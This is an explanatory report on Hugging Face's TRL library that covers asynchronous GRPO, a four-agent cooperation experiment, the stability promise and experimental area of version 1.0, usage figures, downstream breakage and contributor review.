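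This test showed that asynchronous training can work without a fast link between machines. Whether such a small adapter can learn as much as a full update will depend on the task.

*vLLM Serving for GRPO Training* appears to be a documentation page for Axolotl, a training tool built on TRL. It gives similar figures for larger adapters. Each transfer is about 40 megabytes instead of at least 1.4 gigabytes, and takes about 200 milliseconds instead of 350 milliseconds to more than five seconds. These figures support the general approach, but they come from developers whose software has the same feature.

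Independent evidence on TRL's speed is scarce. Red Hat's *async grpo open fast and performant* (2025) compared the company's own asynchronous GRPO library with TRL and ByteDance's VERL. The test reproduced DeepScaleR, a project that trained a model to solve maths problems. Red Hat advertised its library's efficiency as "top-tier" and had an obvious interest in the outcome, as Hugging Face does in its own tests. The comparison also dates from April 2025, before TRL could share GPUs between training and vLLM or run GRPO asynchronously, so it is a poor guide to the current library. There appears to be no recent comparison by a group without its own library to promote.

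### Four agents with one model

On 26 November 2026, Rasul and Ben Burtenshaw, a machine learning engineer at Hugging Face who produces teaching material, published an experiment in which several agents learned to cooperate. It reproduces a task from a paper by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is the first post in a series on multi-agent systems.

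Four agents share a single copy of Qwen3-0.6B's weights, but each has its own conversation. Each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99 and knows only that number and its teammates' names. The agents can send and read messages, and the team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in ascending order. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the reward:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens used ÷ 36,864) if the team succeeds, and 0 if it fails

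Each team had a total budget of 36,864 tokens, and a correct answer that used half of it earned a reward of 0.875. Messages earned no reward in themselves. For each update, teams attempted 32 problems eight times each. The training code compared the eight attempts at each problem, as GRPO does, and gave all four agents the same credit.

In the main run of 75 updates, the success rate rose from an average of 6.6 per cent over the first five updates to 82.3 per cent over the last five. The average number of tokens per attempt fell from about 12,800 to 8,000, even though the agents sent more messages, 6.3 per attempt instead of 3.5. Most of the extra messages went to the whole team. The final model solved 26 of the 32 problems that the developers had kept out of training, or 81 per cent. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 91 per cent, still far above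 the starting point.

Making more attempts per problem worked less well than training. Early in the run, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 37.5 per cent of problems, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. After training, a single attempt did much better and used about 8,000 tokens. This comparison leaves out the compute used for training, which took eight H200 GPUs, seven of them just to generate text.

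The experiment shows that a small model can learn to share information when the task requires it. It can't show that a team is better than a single agent, because no agent could solve the problem without the others' numbers. 智东西 cites an Anthropic experiment from August in which 45 cooperating agents used about as many tokens per software vulnerability as agents working independently. Later posts in Hugging Face's series are due to compare teams with single agents, given the same budget, on tasks that one agent can complete alone.

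The TRL team ran a smaller, tutorial version on two H100 GPUs for about 4.8 hours, and after 50 updates the agents solved 60.9 per cent of held-out problems. 智东西 says the main run also used TRL, but the Japanese news site oaoage presents the two runs separately, so the main run's 82.3 per cent is not secure evidence about TRL. The tutorial used fewer team attempts, about 150 per update and 7,500 in all, compared with 256 and 19,200 in the main run, so its lower score does not mean that TRL trains less well. Hugging Face says the tutorial costs roughly $50 for five hours on two H200s, although Burtenshaw gave a figure of about $20 on X.

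## Why version 1.0 promised stability, and what users and contributors show

Before version 1.0, any release of TRL could break existing code. Hugging Face titled its notes for version 0.12.0 *Major and breaking changes*. With version 1.0, the maintainers promised to change the stable core more carefully, and Hugging Face explained their reasons in the announcement.

### The maintainers' argument

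The argument starts with the frequent changes in post-training methods. The field moved from PPO to DPO, then to GRPO with programs that check answers, and with each move, parts that had seemed essential became optional.

When PPO was the standard method, a developer might have designed a library around learned reward models. DPO would have made that design unnecessary, and GRPO would then have broken it, because GRPO's reward can be an ordinary Python function. The maintainers concluded that they couldn't predict which parts would last, so they should make the code easy to change.

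Downstream projects need stability. Unsloth and Axolotl had built directly on TRL's trainers, so a renamed argument or a new default in TRL could stop their software from working. According to Hugging Face, people were already treating TRL as stable. With version 1.0, the company acknowledged this without implying that the research had settled.

The split between a stable core and an experimental area is meant to let TRL include immature methods while staying reliable for downstream projects. Hugging Face argues that TRL would become irrelevant within months if it refused such methods. If it put them all in the stable core, downstream projects would break each time a method didn't work as expected.

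For the same reason, TRL's maintainers duplicate code that programmers would normally put in one place. DPO and KTO both learn from fixed datasets, so both could depend on a general "offline trainer". The maintainers prefer two independent trainers, each with its own copy of the code, because a later change for KTO can't then break DPO. The trainers still share some code, since they all build on the general trainer in Transformers.

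Their main example is the RLOO and GRPO trainers. Large parts of the two are the same almost line for line, and the maintainers deliberately keep them aligned. Their example of a mistake is Judge, a common interface for different ways of evaluating a model's outputs. It didn't match how people approached evaluation, and hardly anyone used it. Hugging Face now thinks separate tools without the common interface would have been more useful.

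The maintainers held this view long before they wrote the announcement. *trl metrics*, a dataset of comments from TRL's GitHub page, includes an exchange from January 2025 about a proposed base class for online trainers. Gallouédec replied that the maintainers had tried base classes several times and found them harder to maintain, develop and debug. He even wondered whether Nash-MD and XPO should have shared code with Online DPO. The maintainers' 2026 argument is more convincing because they had already tried the alternative.

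However, duplication means that someone has to copy each improvement. Version 0.23.0 added Beeching's option to put vLLM to sleep during updates, which Hugging Face labelled as a feature for both GRPO and RLOO, but RLOO still needed a separate pull request from Paniego in the next version. On a larger scale, KTO had diverged from DPO, and it took dozens of small changes to bring it back into line.

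### What the promise covers

Under semantic versioning, a version number has three parts. A change in the last part means bug fixes, a change in the middle part means new features, and a change in the first part means existing code may break. A program that uses only the stable core of version 1.0 should therefore still run on version 1.12.

The experimental area has no such protection. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, the maintainers may change or remove any part of it in any release, without a deprecation period. They advise against using it in production and may leave a feature's bugs unfixed until it is promoted. Users don't receive separate development branches, so the maintainers include this code in the published package to let early adopters try new methods and report problems.

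A new method is supposed to pass through four stages:

1. Its developer builds a prototype outside the main repository.
2. The method enters the experimental area when it is ready for early users.
3. The developer adds tests, a short guide and an example.
4. The maintainers promote it once its interface is stable and there is clear interest from users.

The maintainers also weigh how much a method is used against the work of maintaining it. Hugging Face gives no threshold for either, so promotion to stable depends on the maintainers' judgment. In March they named KTO and four distillation methods as candidates. By August KTO was stable, and so was DistillationTrainer, which was not one of the four.

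Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1* lists only three kinds of breaking change:

- GRPO and RLOO now run vLLM in the same process as training by default. They previously expected a separate server. A user who relied on the old default has to ask for the server explicitly, or generation and training will compete for memory on the same GPUs.
- One option for packing short examples together in SFT has a new name. The old name still works for a few versions.
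- The SFT, DPO and reward-model trainers no longer remove empty values from datasets. Some storage formats add these values when records have different fields. If one tool call has a "city" and another has a "date", for example, each may acquire an empty version of the other's field. Users with older datasets may need to remove such values themselves.

The list is short partly because version 0.29.0 had already introduced most of the structural changes. According to PyPI, that version was released on 25 February 2026, less than five weeks before version 1.0. Hugging Face was right that moving from 0.29 to 1.0 took little work, but users of older versions had much more to change.

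### How many people use it

Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other libraries in the announcement. These are its figures for the six with the most downloads, as of 31 March 2026:

| Library | Downloads a month | GitHub stars | Latest release | Infrastructure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 | Same day | Low |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 | 11 months earlier | Low |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 | None | Low (cloud service) |
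| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 | 1 week earlier | Very high |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 | 3 months earlier | Low |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 | 1 day earlier | High |

TRL had about eight times as many downloads as torchtune, the next most downloaded library. Its monthly downloads had grown by about 80 per cent since August 2025, when Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.67 million.

Downloads are a poor count of users, though. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the figures "highly inaccurate". Python's installer keeps local copies of packages, which lowers the count. Companies that run their own copies of the index can raise or lower it, and some people inflate it with scripts. PyPI Stats' *FAQs* adds that the figures include downloads by automated build and test systems, which are hard to separate from downloads by people. A company that tests 50 code changes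 a day, each in 20 fresh environments, could generate 30,000 downloads a month, more than LLaMA-Factory's total.

TRL's figure also includes people who install it without choosing to, because installing a downstream project usually installs TRL as well. These people use TRL but may never write any code for it.

GitHub stars give a different ranking. LLaMA-Factory had almost four times as many as TRL, and veRL also had more. But a star is only a bookmark, and people rarely remove one when they stop using a project. LLaMA-Factory is also only partly a competitor, since it uses TRL for PPO and several preference methods, according to Hugging Face's table.

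Gallouédec also cited more than 130,000 public models on Hugging Face trained with TRL. This is better evidence of real use, because somebody had to complete a training run and upload the result. The count still includes classroom exercises and repeated attempts, and it leaves out private models. Together, the figures are good evidence that TRL is very widely used, but they can't show that it has eight times as many users as any other library.

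### Breadth against scale

Hugging Face concedes that other libraries are better suited to the largest models. It reports that veRL has handled a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.34 terabytes, which requires 17 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times more memory.

TRL can spread a model's weights over several machines, but it has no built-in tensor parallelism, which divides the calculations inside each layer among GPUs. The maintainers also list expert parallelism as future work. It helps with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, by placing different groups of weights on different GPUs. For a laboratory that trains very large models, these gaps could matter more than the number of methods TRL offers, because a small loss of efficiency is expensive when hundreds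 of GPUs are running.

Libraries built for scale can also keep up with research. Prime Intellect, the company behind PRIME-RL, documents a method called MaxRL that divides by the group's average reward, where GRPO divides by the spread of rewards. This makes MaxRL put more emphasis on difficult problems. If a model solves a problem once in four attempts, the correct answer gets a weight of 3 under MaxRL and about 1.7 under GRPO. If it solves the problem three times in four, each correct answer gets about 0.33 under MaxRL and 0.58 under GRPO.

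Hugging Face replies that TRL has a different purpose. It covers SFT, preference methods, distillation and reinforcement learning, and a user can start with a single GPU. veRL needs Ray, which coordinates work across machines, and a separate engine for generating text. Someone training a small model has little use for this extra capacity and would have more software to maintain.

The maintainers also want TRL to help beginners and AI agents notice failing runs. One planned warning would appear when all the responses in a group earn almost the same reward, with a suggestion to change the reward function.

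The reply is reasonable, but the comparison favours TRL. Hugging Face chose the categories, including integration with its own website, and made the qualitative ratings itself. It presents the table as a guide to what each library is for and says TRL isn't the best on every measure. The table is better evidence for those claims than for an overall ranking.

### The cost of change downstream

The clearest example of the extra work for other developers comes from ms-swift, a training framework from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing platform. In *bump trl to 0.29*, the developer hjh0119 (2026) proposed the changes needed to support TRL 0.29 about a month after its release. According to a summary by Google's code-review bot, ms-swift had to reimplement the DPO loss, the calculation of the fixed model's probabilities and other methods it had previously taken from TRL. It also had to restore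 three settings that TRL had removed, so that its users' configurations would still work.

The bot found a possible bug in the new code. With one type of loss, the label smoothing setting would change permanently from 0 to 0.001 the first time the function ran, which could affect later calculations. Rewriting code to keep up with TRL can therefore introduce new errors. The proposal was still open in late March, so ms-swift's developers may have fixed this before adopting the code.

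Unsloth depends on TRL even more closely. It edits the source code of TRL's trainers when a program starts, and the edit can fail if that code has changed. Users then see an error with instructions to report a bug to Unsloth. Semantic versioning offers only limited protection because it covers the features TRL offers to users, while Unsloth also relies on the code that implements them. Hugging Face says changes in TRL broke Unsloth and Axolotl in the same way, but gives no specific incident for either.

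Ordinary users also have problems using TRL with other libraries. In the comments from January 2025, one person got PPO working again by installing an older version of Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running training on different hardware. Another found that image data disappeared unless they changed a setting inherited from Transformers. Rasul offered to investigate a third report, and Gallouédec often answered others within a day. Ecosyste.ms calculated that issues opened in the year to August 2025 took an average of 7 days to close, compared with 25 days over the project's history. Part of this difference arises because recent issues that take a long time to resolve are still open, so the average excludes them.

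Since version 1.0, the maintainers have kept the formal promise, at least in their version numbers. PyPI lists 16 later releases, up to version 1.12.0, and none is a new major version. Four were patch releases, which normally fix bugs. Version 1.2 deprecated an option for generating text, which gave its users notice before removal. Version 1.3 fixed an error in how SFT calculated entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, and version 1.4 fixed a memory leak of more than five gigabytes.

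These bugs could disrupt someone's work, but they don't break the promise. The promise also doesn't cover the experimental area, so code that uses that area may have stopped working even though there has been no version 2.0.

### Outside contributors and review

By August 2025, Ecosyste.ms had recorded pull requests from 404 people, including 270 in the previous year. Its records are incomplete, so the true total is probably higher. Roughly 60 per cent of the pull requests had been merged. The fifteen most active people submitted 56 per cent of all recorded pull requests, and the other 389 averaged about one and a half each. TRL therefore has a small group of regular developers and many people who fix one problem and leave.

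Researchers sometimes add their own methods to TRL or maintain them. Hugging Face credits the CPO trainer to the user fe1ixxu, who appears to be Haoran Xu, the CPO paper's first author. The user kawine, apparently KTO's first author, Kawin Ethayarajh, helped fix KTO trainer runs that stopped responding. The user t1101675, apparently MiniLLM's first author, Yuxian Gu, contributed MiniLLM and corrected its settings before the release. Authors know their methods well, which reduces the risk of mistakes, but they have less reason to maintain the code once they move on to other research.

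Volunteers have also done much of the cleanup. Behrooz Azarkhalili, who made most of the moves to the experimental area in version 0.26.0, also deleted outdated guides and extended RLOO to models that take images. In late 2025, he proposed moving TRL's connection to Mergekit, a tool that combines the weights of several models. His proposal quotes a comment that nobody seemed to be using the feature. Low use is rarely given in writing as a reason for demotion, and the proposal includes no figures. He added a separate documentation page at a reviewer's request, but the release notes credit Gallouédec with the final move.

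Companies contribute integrations with their own products. In October 2025 kamran-rapidfireAI (2025), an account belonging to RapidFire AI, submitted a guide to using the company's software with TRL. The software runs several training experiments at once, which the company said made experimentation 16 to 24 times faster. Gallouédec approved the guide after one comment about the name of an argument, and merged it three days after it was submitted. Nothing in the discussion suggests that he tested the speed claim, so the claim's appearance in TRL's documentation is not independent evidence for it.

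For most changes, automated tests run, a maintainer comments, and the contributor revises the proposal. Maintainers often edit the code themselves, and Gallouédec asked RapidFire AI for permission to do so. They also judge whether a failed test matters. In January 2025, Gallouédec ignored one failure because a new release of Transformers caused it.

Review can also involve working through the mathematics in public. In the same month, Gallouédec examined GRPO's formula in the comments on a pull request. If the model updates only once per batch, its probabilities before and after sampling are the same, and the rewards in each group, measured from their average, cancel out. The formula then reduces to

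objective = −β × KL

He concluded that GRPO only keeps the model close to its fixed copy. This is true of the objective's value but not of its gradient, which determines how the weights change. Making a well-rewarded response slightly more likely still increases the objective, so the model also learns from the rewards.

The pull request existed by 13 January, a week before DeepSeek released R1, so the release can't have prompted the maintainers to start work on GRPO. It may have encouraged them to publish the trainer quickly.

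TRL has no clear public policy on contributions written by AI. In January 2026 Ecosyste.ms found a contribution guide in the repository, but no instructions for AI coding agents and no document on how the project makes decisions. Hugging Face does address AI-written contributions to TRL's sister library in its *Transformers documentation*, where it asks contributors to run the relevant tests before requesting a review and warns that maintainers may close some pull requests without reading them.

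The TRL project has accepted some help from AI. Example notebooks that Paniego added in October 2025 list GitHub Copilot as a co-author, though Copilot may have made only a small suggestion. Earlier that year, the contributor August-murr proposed using GPT-4o to sort new issues by topic. Gallouédec liked the idea but thought the task was too simple to need GPT-4o, so August-murr switched to an open Llama model.
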